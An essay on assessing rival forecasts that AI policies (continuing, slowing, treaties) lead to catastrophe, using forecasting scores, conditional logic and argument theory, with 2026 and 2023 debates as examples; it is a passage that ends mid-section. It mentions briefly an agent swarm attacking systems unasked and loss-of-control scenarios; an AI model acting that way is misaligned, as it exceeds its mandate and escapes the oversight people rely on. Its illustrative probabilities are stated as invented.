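# How to assess claims that an AI policy would lead to catastrophe when there is no direct evidence

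## Why each side predicts disaster from the other side's policy

People who argue about AI policy often predict that the policy they oppose will end in disaster. Such a prediction is a conditional catastrophic forecast, a claim that if a government or an industry adopts a given policy, a disaster will follow or become more likely. Politicians and strategists made such forecasts about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and researchers, companies and governments have recently made them about how fast companies build AI. These forecasts are hard to judge because the disaster has never happened, and a country that follows one policy never finds out what would have happened under the other.

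The present dispute involves two opposing forecasts of this kind. The warning against continuing is that catastrophe becomes much more likely if development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, which a handful of companies build, goes on at its present pace. The catastrophe is usually loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them and people can no longer shut them down. The warning against slowing is that if the United States slows frontier AI development, a rival gains the lead and catastrophe becomes much more likely. The rival is usually China, though smaller AI companies make a related argument about the few leading firms.

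### The dispute of autumn 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted and endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and every country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and much of the later dispute has been about that difficulty.

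On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further and called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because AI systems now do part of the work of building the next ones. He feared that this process could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. He also cited the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

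Amodei argues that slowing down would give researchers more time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their makers intend. He thinks today's models are rich material for this research. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. His argument depends on both conditions, and he puts no number on the risk or the reduction. To slow training without stopping it, he proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

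Paul Christiano co-invented one of the main methods for training chatbots and is a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency. In lectures that November, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Current policy is less reckless than that, so the estimate does not apply directly to the present pace. He hopes for better odds, but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

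According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Amodei's rivals Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, known for his work at Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with him. President Donald Trump disagreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), he said the day after the essay appeared that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On the Monday, he described the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. He also considers fears of rogue AI overblown. On that view, a slowdown would give up the American lead for very little added safety.

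Amodei accepts much of the warning against slowing. He wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and he wants Washington to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Trump therefore disagree about how large each danger is and whether a country can slow down without losing its lead. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown would preserve the lead, but Trump does not see that as an option.

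A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay fearmongering and said that confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, which is another forecast of harm from someone else's policy. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* read the essay as a plan for containing China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by WYSO, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access to computing power. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed that both countries freeze the training and release of new models until they can ensure that AI will not escape human control. Amodei would accept a deal only if it were either fully verifiable or so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival.

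Smaller companies fear that a freeze would benefit the largest AI companies. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* collected their objections in September. David Bellamy, whose institute builds open-source AI tools, estimated that its model was about six months behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the firms that already have the most computing power, capital and customers. Four customers of AI companies have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over what they allege is an illegal agreement to slow development.

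These objectors have a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the companies they criticise, but we can't tell from either side's motives whether the forecast is right. Bellamy and Frosst predict a less competitive market, which is not in itself a catastrophe. To predict a catastrophe, a critic also has to claim that control of advanced AI would give a few firms lasting power over everybody else.

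The two sides still disagreed at the end of November, but Amodei reported that the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had backed industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* noted on 3 December that Anthropic had just delayed its next model to make it safer and more secure.

In the same month, two writers on the forum LessWrong set out the opposing fears. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argued that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She added that badly designed rules would mostly slow things down by accident, which is a form of the smaller error, overregulation. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. She compares people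 who fear this to someone on fire who refuses to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

Three weeks later, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026) predicted what Grace considers unlikely, that a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little money and little progress. In wolajacy's account, AI progress is driven by steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment, and the investment depends on momentum. A pause would break that momentum and frighten the markets. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. This argument depends on the winter lasting, however, and the AI winters of the 1970s and around 1990 both ended.

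Grace and wolajacy also disagree about how valuable a world without superintelligence would be, and no forecast can settle that. But they give opposite answers to one factual question, whether a pause would end, and evidence could change their minds about it.

### The pause debate of 2023

Most of these arguments are at least three years old. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, and thousands of people signed it. Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on whether to pause. *Pause For Thought*, by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is a guide to the debate. Every participant thought AI was dangerous and might destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it could work and whether it would make matters better or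 worse. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause the letter had proposed.

That debate produced two warnings against pausing. The first is about computing power. AI improves because researchers find better methods and because chips get faster and cheaper, and a pause on training large models would slow the first slightly and the second hardly at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the accumulated hardware, and capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually. Alexander calls this stored-up potential "compute overhang". On this argument, a jump is worse because gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before they face powerful ones. The warning is strongest against a short pause that doesn't restrict chip production.

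The second warning is that a pause would make careful countries and companies fall behind. If America pauses and China does not, China catches up while America makes no progress. The same holds among companies, since those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

The one benefit to weigh against both was more time for alignment research and political preparation. Alignment research goes better with advanced models to experiment on, so some participants wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous, for slightly less time than the lead over the nearest rival. But Alexander pointed out that nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. Amodei's position in 2026 is close to those participants' position. He thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the models available would have been like studying human psychology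 by experimenting on bacteria, and that the models are now good enough to learn from.

Others in 2023 wanted to pause until a regulator was in place. Alexander's assessment of that plan anticipates Grace's argument. Judging by drugs and housing, he wrote, regulators predictably prevent a great many good things along with the bad ones. That result is depressing if you expect AI to cause nothing worse than more spam, but it may be acceptable if you expect AI to destroy the world.

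In 2026 Alexander made a sharper version of the warning that those who are careful fall behind. He supports a global pause, but he criticised campaigners who call on companies, employees and countries to stop immediately, whatever anyone else does. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the reasoning is that a global pause probably will not happen, so a large share of the good outcomes are in worlds where the race continues, and there it helps to have people who take alignment seriously inside the leading companies.

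Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that this refutes only the crudest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, Alexander complained that the public debate has mostly not got past the false claim that any pause must be unilateral.

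### Chips and open models

Supporters and opponents of export controls on advanced chips each say that the other side's policy gives China the advantage. Amodei wants to keep the controls because he fears a Chinese lead. A Townhall opinion column, *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026), blames restrictions on technology sales for China's progress. It says that China, cut off from American suppliers, developed its own technology and began to sell it around the world.

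The other dispute concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. People who want to restrict their release fear that a dangerous model, once public, can never be recalled. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay against such restrictions, warns that if AI does become powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, restriction could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. *On the frustration of agreeing with everyone about AI* (2026) finds both fears convincing. It supports regulation and treaties, and also agrees that power becomes concentrated when everyone depends on a few providers.

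### Why nobody has direct evidence

Direct evidence for either warning would resemble a medical trial. Researchers would need to observe many societies on the verge of very powerful AI, some of which slowed down and some of which did not, and count the catastrophes in each group. No society has been through this. At most one of the rival policies will be tried at a given moment, so people can only argue about what the other would have done.

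Some people conclude that governments should wait. One commenter on the 2023 post *AI pause will likely backfire* asked what empirical evidence of an existential risk policymakers had, and observed that concern among many experts is not the same as evidence. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer who writes as prof serious (2026) argues more carefully that rules based on speculative harms can entrench mistaken assumptions, protect incumbents and obstruct the experiments that help people understand a risk. He would rather governments build the technical capacity to detect harm early and act on it fast. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who does want AI regulated, told Schlott in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* that he is terrified of what a democracy does when fear leads it to regulate something it does not understand.

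Waiting for evidence is a sound policy when small harms come before large ones and leave time to respond, but it fails when the first clear proof is the disaster itself. A contributor to the 2023 discussion *Debate series should we push for a pause on the development* argued that a pause needs laws, treaties and public support, all of which take time, so a government that starts only when tests detect dangerous capabilities is starting at the last possible moment. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. The same problem arises in the argument against slowing down, because if a rival's lead in AI were decisive, a government that waited for proof of it would get that proof too late to catch up.

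### How both sides came to be right about Gorbachev

People may not learn which side was right even after events have played out. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built his career on one case where they didn't, which he describes in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. In 1984, Americans were arguing bitterly over policy towards the Soviet Union. Liberals generally feared that the Reagan administration would escalate the conflict into a nuclear confrontation or even nuclear war, and would drive Soviet leaders back towards Stalinism. Conservatives thought the United States could contain and deter the Soviet Union, but that the Soviet system would never change. The liberal fear was a forecast of catastrophe if the existing policy continued.

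Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and introduced reforms that ended with the Soviet state dissolving. Neither camp had expected anything like this, yet Tetlock recalled that "virtually everybody" felt they were right in some fashion. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change, while liberals said the Soviet economy was crumbling and the change would have happened anyway.

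Tetlock points out that both explanations, though they sound like statements of fact, rest on guesses about what would have happened without Reagan. Anyone who says that Reagan made no difference is assuming that the Soviet Union would have collapsed in the same way under two terms of Jimmy Carter and two of Walter Mondale. An AI slowdown could lead to the same kind of dispute. If the United States slowed down and no catastrophe came, one side would credit the slowdown and the other would say that there had never been any danger.

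Tetlock responded by asking experts for probabilities of future events and later checking how often they were right. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they were overconfident. When they said they were 85 percent confident, they were right roughly 65 to 70 percent of the time.

### The vocabulary of scored forecasts

Tetlock's method needs a few terms.

- Probability: a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) for how likely an event is. It should rain after about seven in ten of the forecasts that give rain a probability of 0.7.
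- Conditional probability, written P(Y|X): how likely Y is among the cases in which X happens, whatever the reason X happens. If 40 of the 100 flights that left in snow arrived late, P(late|snow) is 0.4.
- Base rate: how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. If 3 of the last 60 launches of a rocket failed, the base rate of failure is 5 percent.
- Resolution: a forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known and someone can score the forecasts. "Will Greece leave the eurozone this year?" resolves on the day Greece leaves, or else on 31 December.
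- Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

For N questions with forecasts f and outcomes o, the Brier score is

(1/N) × [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_N − o_N)²].

A person who answers 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25. If Tetlock's experts were right 67.5 percent of the time, the middle of his range, on the questions where they were 85 percent confident, their average score on those questions was 0.675 × 0.0225 + 0.325 × 0.7225, which is also 0.25. They would have scored just as well by answering 0.5 to each of them.

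Scoring works well for questions like the one about Greece, which are numerous and resolve within months. It works badly for the two warnings about AI, because there is no base rate of catastrophe among societies that reached this point. A single outcome also does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones when the event is rare. Suppose that in 1984 one person had put the chance of nuclear war at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. No war came, so their scores on the question are 0.01 and 0.000001. Their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, but their scores differ by less than the penalty for one wrong guess about Spanish bond yields.

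Grace and wolajacy disagree about how likely AI development would be to stay stopped for a very long time if it were paused. If no government pauses it, there will never be an outcome to score their estimates against.

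## Writing out exactly what each side claims

Grace and wolajacy both take a position on whether a pause would end, so their claims can contradict each other. Much of the public dispute lacks claims that definite. When reporters asked Trump in September whether AI companies should slow down, he replied that "very negative forces" were bringing up things that won't happen, but didn't say which things, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks* (2026). The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A 2 percent chance of that would be consistent with their belief, and also with Trump's reply if he meant that such an outcome is unlikely. Nobody can tell which of them to believe without a definite claim from each.

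### Six things to write down

A claim that evidence could count for or against has six parts.

- Policy: who has to do what, from when until when, and what happens to those who refuse. This is the antecedent, the "if" part of the claim.
- Comparison policy: what the same companies or governments would do instead.
- Outcome: the disaster, with a threshold that an outsider could check.
- Time limit: the date by which the disaster either has happened or has not.
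- Mechanism: the steps by which the policy leads to the disaster.
- Probability: one number for the disaster under the policy and another under the comparison policy.

The policy comes first because AI has no single probability of disaster. Amodei writes in his November essay that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, for instance on how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says people used to imagine building AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe. Anyone who gives one number for the risk from AI has averaged over guesses about what companies and governments will do.

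Amodei's September forecast about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet has most of the six parts. It gives a mechanism (the swarm builds a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers), potential damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a deadline of September 2027. But he wrote only that such a swarm could be capable of this, and he gave no probability, so he would not be shown wrong if nothing like it happened by then. A version that could be checked might put the probability that AI agents acting without instructions will cause at least $100 billion in damage by 12 September 2027 at 5 percent if American companies go on setting their own pace, and at 3 percent if they adopt his plan. These percentages are made up, but people who disagree with them can now give their own.

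### The two warnings in full

The table does the same for the warning against continuing and the warning against slowing. All its probabilities are invented for illustration.

| | Warning against continuing | Warning against slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | From 2027 to the end of 2029, companies everywhere set their own pace under the laws now in force. | From 2027 to the end of 2029, a US law limits how fast American companies may improve frontier models. Evaluators inside the companies enforce it. China accepts no limit. |
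| Comparison policy | A treaty puts the same limit on American and Chinese companies, and inspectors verify it. | Companies everywhere set their own pace. |
| Outcome | AI systems that nobody can shut down kill at least 10 million people, or take power from a major government for good. | A rival government uses its lead in AI to dictate American foreign and defence policy for at least five years. |
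| Time limit | The outcome begins by the end of 2035. | The outcome begins by the end of 2035. |
| Mechanism | AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Capabilities outrun alignment research, and a system with a hidden fault gains power before anyone finds it. | Chinese companies overtake American ones during the limit. They are first to automate AI research, and their government turns the lead into a military advantage that the United States can't match. |
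| Probability | 10 percent, against 4 percent under the treaty | 6 percent, against 2 percent if companies set their own pace |

Writing the warnings out in full reveals choices that are easy to miss in the short versions. Amodei's complaint is that progress is speeding up because AI now helps to build AI. "The present pace" therefore refers to a policy of setting no limit on speed, under which the speed will change from year to year.

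The threshold for calling something a catastrophe matters just as much. A botnet that did $300 billion of damage would be one of the costliest accidents in history but would still fall far short of what Coxon described. If people use "catastrophe" for both, they can give very different probabilities without disagreeing. The smaller companies that fear a freeze would need their own column, with an outcome such as three firms controlling nearly all advanced AI ten years later and an explanation of why that would be a catastrophe.

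Two people may also give the same probability for different reasons. One opponent of a slowdown may expect China to overtake the United States through its own research, and another may expect it to steal American models. Evidence that American companies have tightened their security should reassure only the second.

### One company, one country or a treaty

"Slow down" is the vaguest term in the dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten, participants in the 2023 debate partly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some size, for example those that needed more computing power to train than GPT-4, then the leading model. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export them to countries that stayed out. But participants used "pause" for several different policies that they were defending, and the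 objection about China applies differently to each.

If a single American company slows down, China gains very little. The American lead depends on the fastest American company, so it shrinks only if that company slows, and then only to the runner-up's lead over China. The gain in safety is also small, because the other companies go on as before. The 2023 proposal to pause just before AI became dangerous had one advantage here, which was that the leading company could carry it out without a law or anyone else's agreement.

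The warning is strongest when a US law binds every American company and nothing binds the Chinese ones. The American companies would then fall behind if the law delayed them by more than their lead. In Scott Alexander's example, China is two years behind, so the West could pause for 1.9999 years and stay ahead. If the lead were actually six months, the same pause would leave China about a year and a half ahead.

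Other measures can change the length of the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, besides the existing chip controls, Amodei wants Washington to combine any slowdown with better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. To defend the claim in that title, a critic has to show that China would gain from the slowdown combined with these measures, not just from a slowdown alone.

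The original mechanism stops working under a verified treaty because the rival has to slow down too. The warning becomes a claim about how long a country could train a forbidden model before inspectors noticed, and how far ahead it would be by then. That may still be a serious danger, but assessing it requires evidence about inspections and chips, and estimates of today's American lead are of little help.

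Amodei's plan has steps at all three levels, and he says pacing does not mean halting training. An argument against a halt by America alone therefore doesn't refute him, and an argument for a treaty doesn't support a law that binds only American companies. "Continuing" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the present pace or the more reckless one that Christiano's 50 percent figure applies to.

### What "if" means

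Even when written out in full, the claim is an "if" sentence, and philosophers disagree about what such sentences mean. The simplest account is the material conditional of textbook logic, which makes "if A, then B" false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* notes that this works well for mathematical proofs but badly for ordinary speech, because a material conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. Every warning about a policy that nobody tries would therefore be true. Suppose the United States never slows AI development. Then "if the United States slows down, China will rule the world" is true, and so is "if the United States slows down, China will collapse".

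The material conditional also gives the wrong probabilities. If a fair die lands on an even number, the chance that it shows a six is one in three. But the material conditional "if it lands even, it lands on six" is true when the die shows 1, 3, 5 or 6, so its probability is two in three. The error grows as the antecedent becomes less likely. If a slowdown has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a 5 percent chance of leading to disaster if it does, the material conditional "if there is a slowdown, there will be a disaster" has a probability of 90.5 percent.

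English has at least two kinds of conditional, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* distinguishes with an example from Ernest Adams. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered will accept the indicative conditional "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." But only someone who believes there was a second assassin will accept the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have."

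The same happens with policies. A historian in 2060 who has forgotten what the United States did in 2027 might sensibly guess, "If the country slowed AI development that year, something had frightened Congress." It would be strange to say, "If the country had slowed AI development that year, something would have frightened Congress first," because a slowdown can't cause a fright that came before it. In the first sentence, which is indicative, the slowdown is evidence of its own causes. A government choosing a policy instead needs the interventional probability, which is how likely disaster is if someone deliberately adopts the policy and everything before it stays the same.

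The most influential idea about indicative conditionals comes from a passage by Frank Ramsey that appeared in 1931, after his death. He wrote that when two people argue about "if p, then q" and neither is sure of p, they add p hypothetically to what they know and argue on that basis about q. They are settling how strongly to believe q given p, and if p turns out false, those degrees of belief are void. Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional to a bet that a card will be a king if it is a club, which both sides call off if the card is a heart. In 1965 Adams turned the idea into a rule that confidence in "if A, then B" should equal the conditional probability P(B|A). Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1970 that the rule holds for every conditional, including those that contain other conditionals.

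David Lewis proved in 1976 that this number, P(B|A), can't be the probability of any ordinary proposition. Suppose "if A, then B" were such a proposition and its probability always equalled P(B|A), even after one learned something new. Learning B would raise its probability to 1, and learning not-B would lower it to 0. Before learning either, its probability would have to be the average of 1 and 0 weighted by the chances of B and not-B, which is just P(B). The probability of a six if the die lands even would then be one in six instead of one in three, and the probability of disaster if the United States slows down would equal the overall probability of disaster.

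Stalnaker had also proposed in 1968 that "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the possible world that has A and is otherwise most like ours. An example from Dorothy Edgington shows that this can give a very different number from P(B|A). Someone draws one straw from a hundred, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. The sentence to assess is "if the straw is longer than 10 cm, it is shorter than 15 cm." Only one of the ten straws longer than 10 cm is shorter than 15 cm, so the conditional probability is one in ten. On Stalnaker's account, the closest world in which a 10 cm straw is longer than 10 cm is one where it is 11 cm. The sentence is therefore true of the 90 shortest straws as well as the 11 cm one, which gives it a probability of 91 in 100. A person who judges a slowdown by picturing the mildest one, because it is most like the present, is reasoning in this second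 way, and the mildest slowdown may not be the kind that Congress is likely to pass.

Whether ordinary speakers follow Adams's rule is an open question. Sikorski (2022) argues in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals* that the experimental evidence doesn't support it well. Forecasters can avoid the question by writing "the probability of this outcome, given this policy" instead of using the word "if".

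### Three inferences that fail

Arguments about AI policy often wrongly infer one conditional from another, most commonly "if not A, safety" from "if A, disaster". Even if continuing at the present pace would end in loss of control, it doesn't follow that slowing down would prevent it, since companies might waste the extra time or a slower developer might make the same mistake later. Likewise, even if slowing down would hand China the lead, it doesn't follow that the United States would keep the lead, or keep control of its own systems, by continuing at the present pace.

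It is also a mistake to infer "if A and C, then B" from "if A, then B". "If companies go on at the present pace, they will lose control of an AI system" may be reasonable to believe today. The claim becomes much more doubtful if we add the condition that researchers find a reliable way to read a model's goals. P(B|A) is an average over all the ways A might come about, and adding C selects only some of them. Leaving a condition out is no safer. Shortening Amodei's argument to "if companies slow down, risk will fall greatly" drops his condition that researchers spend the extra time on alignment, which may be harder to meet than the slowdown.

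Finally, "if A, then C" doesn't always follow from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In Adams's counterexample, if Brown wins the election, Smith will retire to private life, and if Smith dies before the election, Brown will win. But it would be absurd to conclude that if Smith dies before the election, he will retire to private life.

A similar argument about AI looks more plausible but is invalid. Its premises are that if China signs a verified treaty, the United States will slow down, and that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead. Its conclusion is that if China signs, China will take the lead. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and the United States slows down in 20 of them. In 18 of those, it slows alone and China takes the lead. In the other two, it slows because China has signed, and China does not take the lead. The probability that the United States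 slows if China signs is then 1, and the probability that China takes the lead if the United States slows is 0.9. But the probability that China takes the lead if it signs is 0.

The argument becomes valid if its second premise includes the condition from the first, so that it reads "if China signs and the United States slows down, China will take the lead." But that premise is plainly false. The same precaution applies when multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a long chain, because each step's probability must assume that all the earlier steps have happened.

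### How both warnings can be true

An objection to a policy has to show that the policy makes disaster more likely, not just that disaster is likely if the policy is adopted. If the United States slows AI development, there will almost certainly be an earthquake in Japan by 2035, but that is not a reason against slowing down. Some recent theories of conditionals, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore also require that the antecedent make a difference to the consequent. For a policy, that difference is the probability of disaster under it minus the probability under the comparison policy.

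The next table adds the missing entries to the invented probabilities above. We assume that at most one of the two disasters happens, so the columns can be added.

| Policy | Loss of control | Domination by a rival | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies set their own pace | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| The United States slows alone | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Verified treaty | 4% | 3% | 7% |

Both warnings are true here. Loss of control is most likely if companies set their own pace, and if the United States slows down alone, a rival is three times as likely to dominate as it would be if nobody slowed down. The warnings would contradict each other only if both sides were describing the same disaster and each compared its opponent's policy with its own.

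With these numbers, slowing alone is one percentage point worse than continuing, and a small change to any entry would reverse that order. A treaty is five points better than continuing. The warning against slowing alone would then be correct, but it wouldn't be an argument against a treaty. It would be a good reason to ask whether a treaty is available.

The last column also gives the two disasters equal weight. People who agree on every probability in the table can still choose different policies if they weigh the disasters differently. For example, someone who thinks loss of control is five times as bad as domination by a rival would score the three policies at 52, 41 and 23, and would prefer slowing alone to continuing.

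### Walton's critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of argument and the questions that test them. Both warnings follow the pattern he calls argument from negative consequences, in which someone argues against an action because it will plausibly have bad consequences. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, regards this as a legitimate way to reason, and people use it when they decide against a medicine because of its side effects.

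The pattern has a twin, the argument from good consequences, for which the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) lists three critical questions. Turned round to fit bad consequences, they are:

- How likely are the bad consequences?
- What evidence supports the claim that they will occur, and is it strong enough?
- Does the action also have good consequences that ought to count?

These questions are useful, but none of them is about the alternative. A policy can have terrible consequences and still be the best one available. Lumer, a critic of Walton's approach, objects that many of the patterns are fallacious when judged by whether they lead to true beliefs and correct choices. This pattern seems open to that objection unless someone compares the policy with an alternative.

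A slippery slope argument is a special case with more premises. In Walton's example, a father warns his daughter Alice not to try heroin at a party. He argues that a first dose would lead to others. She could stop at first, but somewhere in a grey zone she would lose the power to stop, and nobody can say in advance exactly where. After that she couldn't avoid ruin. Walton calls the forces that push a person along the slope "drivers", and here they are first pleasure and then withdrawal symptoms.

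The warning against continuing fits this pattern closely. Each new model is a modest step beyond the last, competition and AI's growing role in AI research drive the steps, and no one knows which model people will be unable to shut down. The warning against slowing is usually a plain argument from consequences, but wolajacy's fear of an AI winter can be written as a slope. Each extension of a pause looks small, investors and researchers gradually leave, and at some unknown point the field can no longer restart.

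Walton writes that one of the most important critical questions about a slippery slope argument is whether somebody can draw a bright line across the grey zone. Legislatures and courts routinely do this when they fix the meaning of a vague term. Amodei attempts to draw such a line in one of the five principles he proposed for legislation in November, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. For a pause, the equivalent would be a law that expires on a fixed date unless Congress votes to renew it. In both cases the critic can fairly ask whether the line would hold once the drivers of the slope pushed against it.

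Many slippery slope arguments reach the public in what Walton calls compressed form, with only the first step and the final disaster. When Britain allowed doctors to create babies with genetic material from three people in 2015, opponents called it the first step on the road to designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure doesn't automatically mean approving others. Walton thinks the reply was right as things stood, because the opponents had not supplied the steps in between. But he thought the argument might be repairable, and he warns that merely calling an argument a slippery slope can unfairly put its author on the defensive. In his earlier article *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, Walton needed eight criteria to sort seven arguments from bad consequences into fallacious and acceptable ones.

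### Hirschman's three objections and their mirror images

The economist Albert Hirschman found that opponents of reform had made the same three objections since the French Revolution. Looking back in The American Prospect on his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, he defined them as perversity (the reform will have the opposite of its intended effect), futility (it will change nothing) and jeopardy (it will endanger what earlier reforms achieved). Critics have since disputed whom he was describing. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* argues that the three objections belong to conservatism in general and that reaction is narrower.

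All three have appeared in the AI dispute. The claim that a pause would build up spare computing power and end in a sudden jump is a perversity argument. The claim that a pause would achieve nothing because other countries would ignore it is a futility argument. The claim that a slowdown would make the United States lose its lead is a jeopardy argument, in a slightly wider sense than Hirschman's. Perversity means that the policy raises the risk it was supposed to lower, futility means that the difference in risk is zero, and jeopardy means that the policy raises some other risk. A critic who uses several of these arguments at once should say which version of the policy each is about, since a pause that slows nobody down can't also make the United States lose its lead.

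While writing the book, Hirschman noticed that reformers had their own versions of these arguments, and he added a chapter about them. Reformers say that disaster is close and people must act at once, whatever the side effects; that history is on their side; or that the reform will strengthen everything good that already exists. The warning against continuing can easily become the first of these claims. Both sides can appeal to history, since a supporter of rapid development can say that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. An example of the third is Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Hirschman did not think such claims were always false, but he advised reformers to look for conflicts between a reform and existing benefits before their opponents did.

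He also advised them to stop predicting disaster and to argue that their policies are right and just. That advice is hard to follow in the AI debate, because the danger of catastrophe is the main reason people give for slowing AI down. A campaigner for higher pensions, by contrast, can stop warning of revolution and still argue that higher pensions are fair.

Giving an argument one of these labels doesn't refute it. The New York Review of Books sums up Hirschman's verdict on the three objections as "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong", which implies that they are sometimes right. Hirschman told reformers to take the objections seriously, because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers.

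Hirschman's own example was a plan to collect child support in the United States by taking it directly from absent fathers' wages. Someone circulated a long list of ways it might backfire, such as fathers pressing for abortions, taking jobs off the books, or moving to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought the list was worth having, but he pointed out that imagining such reactions is very little help in judging how many fathers would behave that way. Even if some did, the plan could still leave poor children better off. Similarly, a critic who warns of a jump in capabilities after a pause needs to estimate how large the jump would be and whether it would outweigh the safety work done in the meantime.

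## Separating what a policy causes from what it goes along with

The probability of catastrophe given a pause in AI development, P(catastrophe|pause), can mislead a government deciding whether to pause. It measures how often catastrophe happens in futures where governments pause, which isn't the same as the effect of pausing. Governments are more likely to pause when AI already looks dangerous, so the futures with a pause include a large share of the dangerous ones. Catastrophe can be common in those futures even if every pause makes it less likely. Similarly, streets full of fire engines have more burning houses than other streets, but sending the engines away wouldn't reduce the number of fires.

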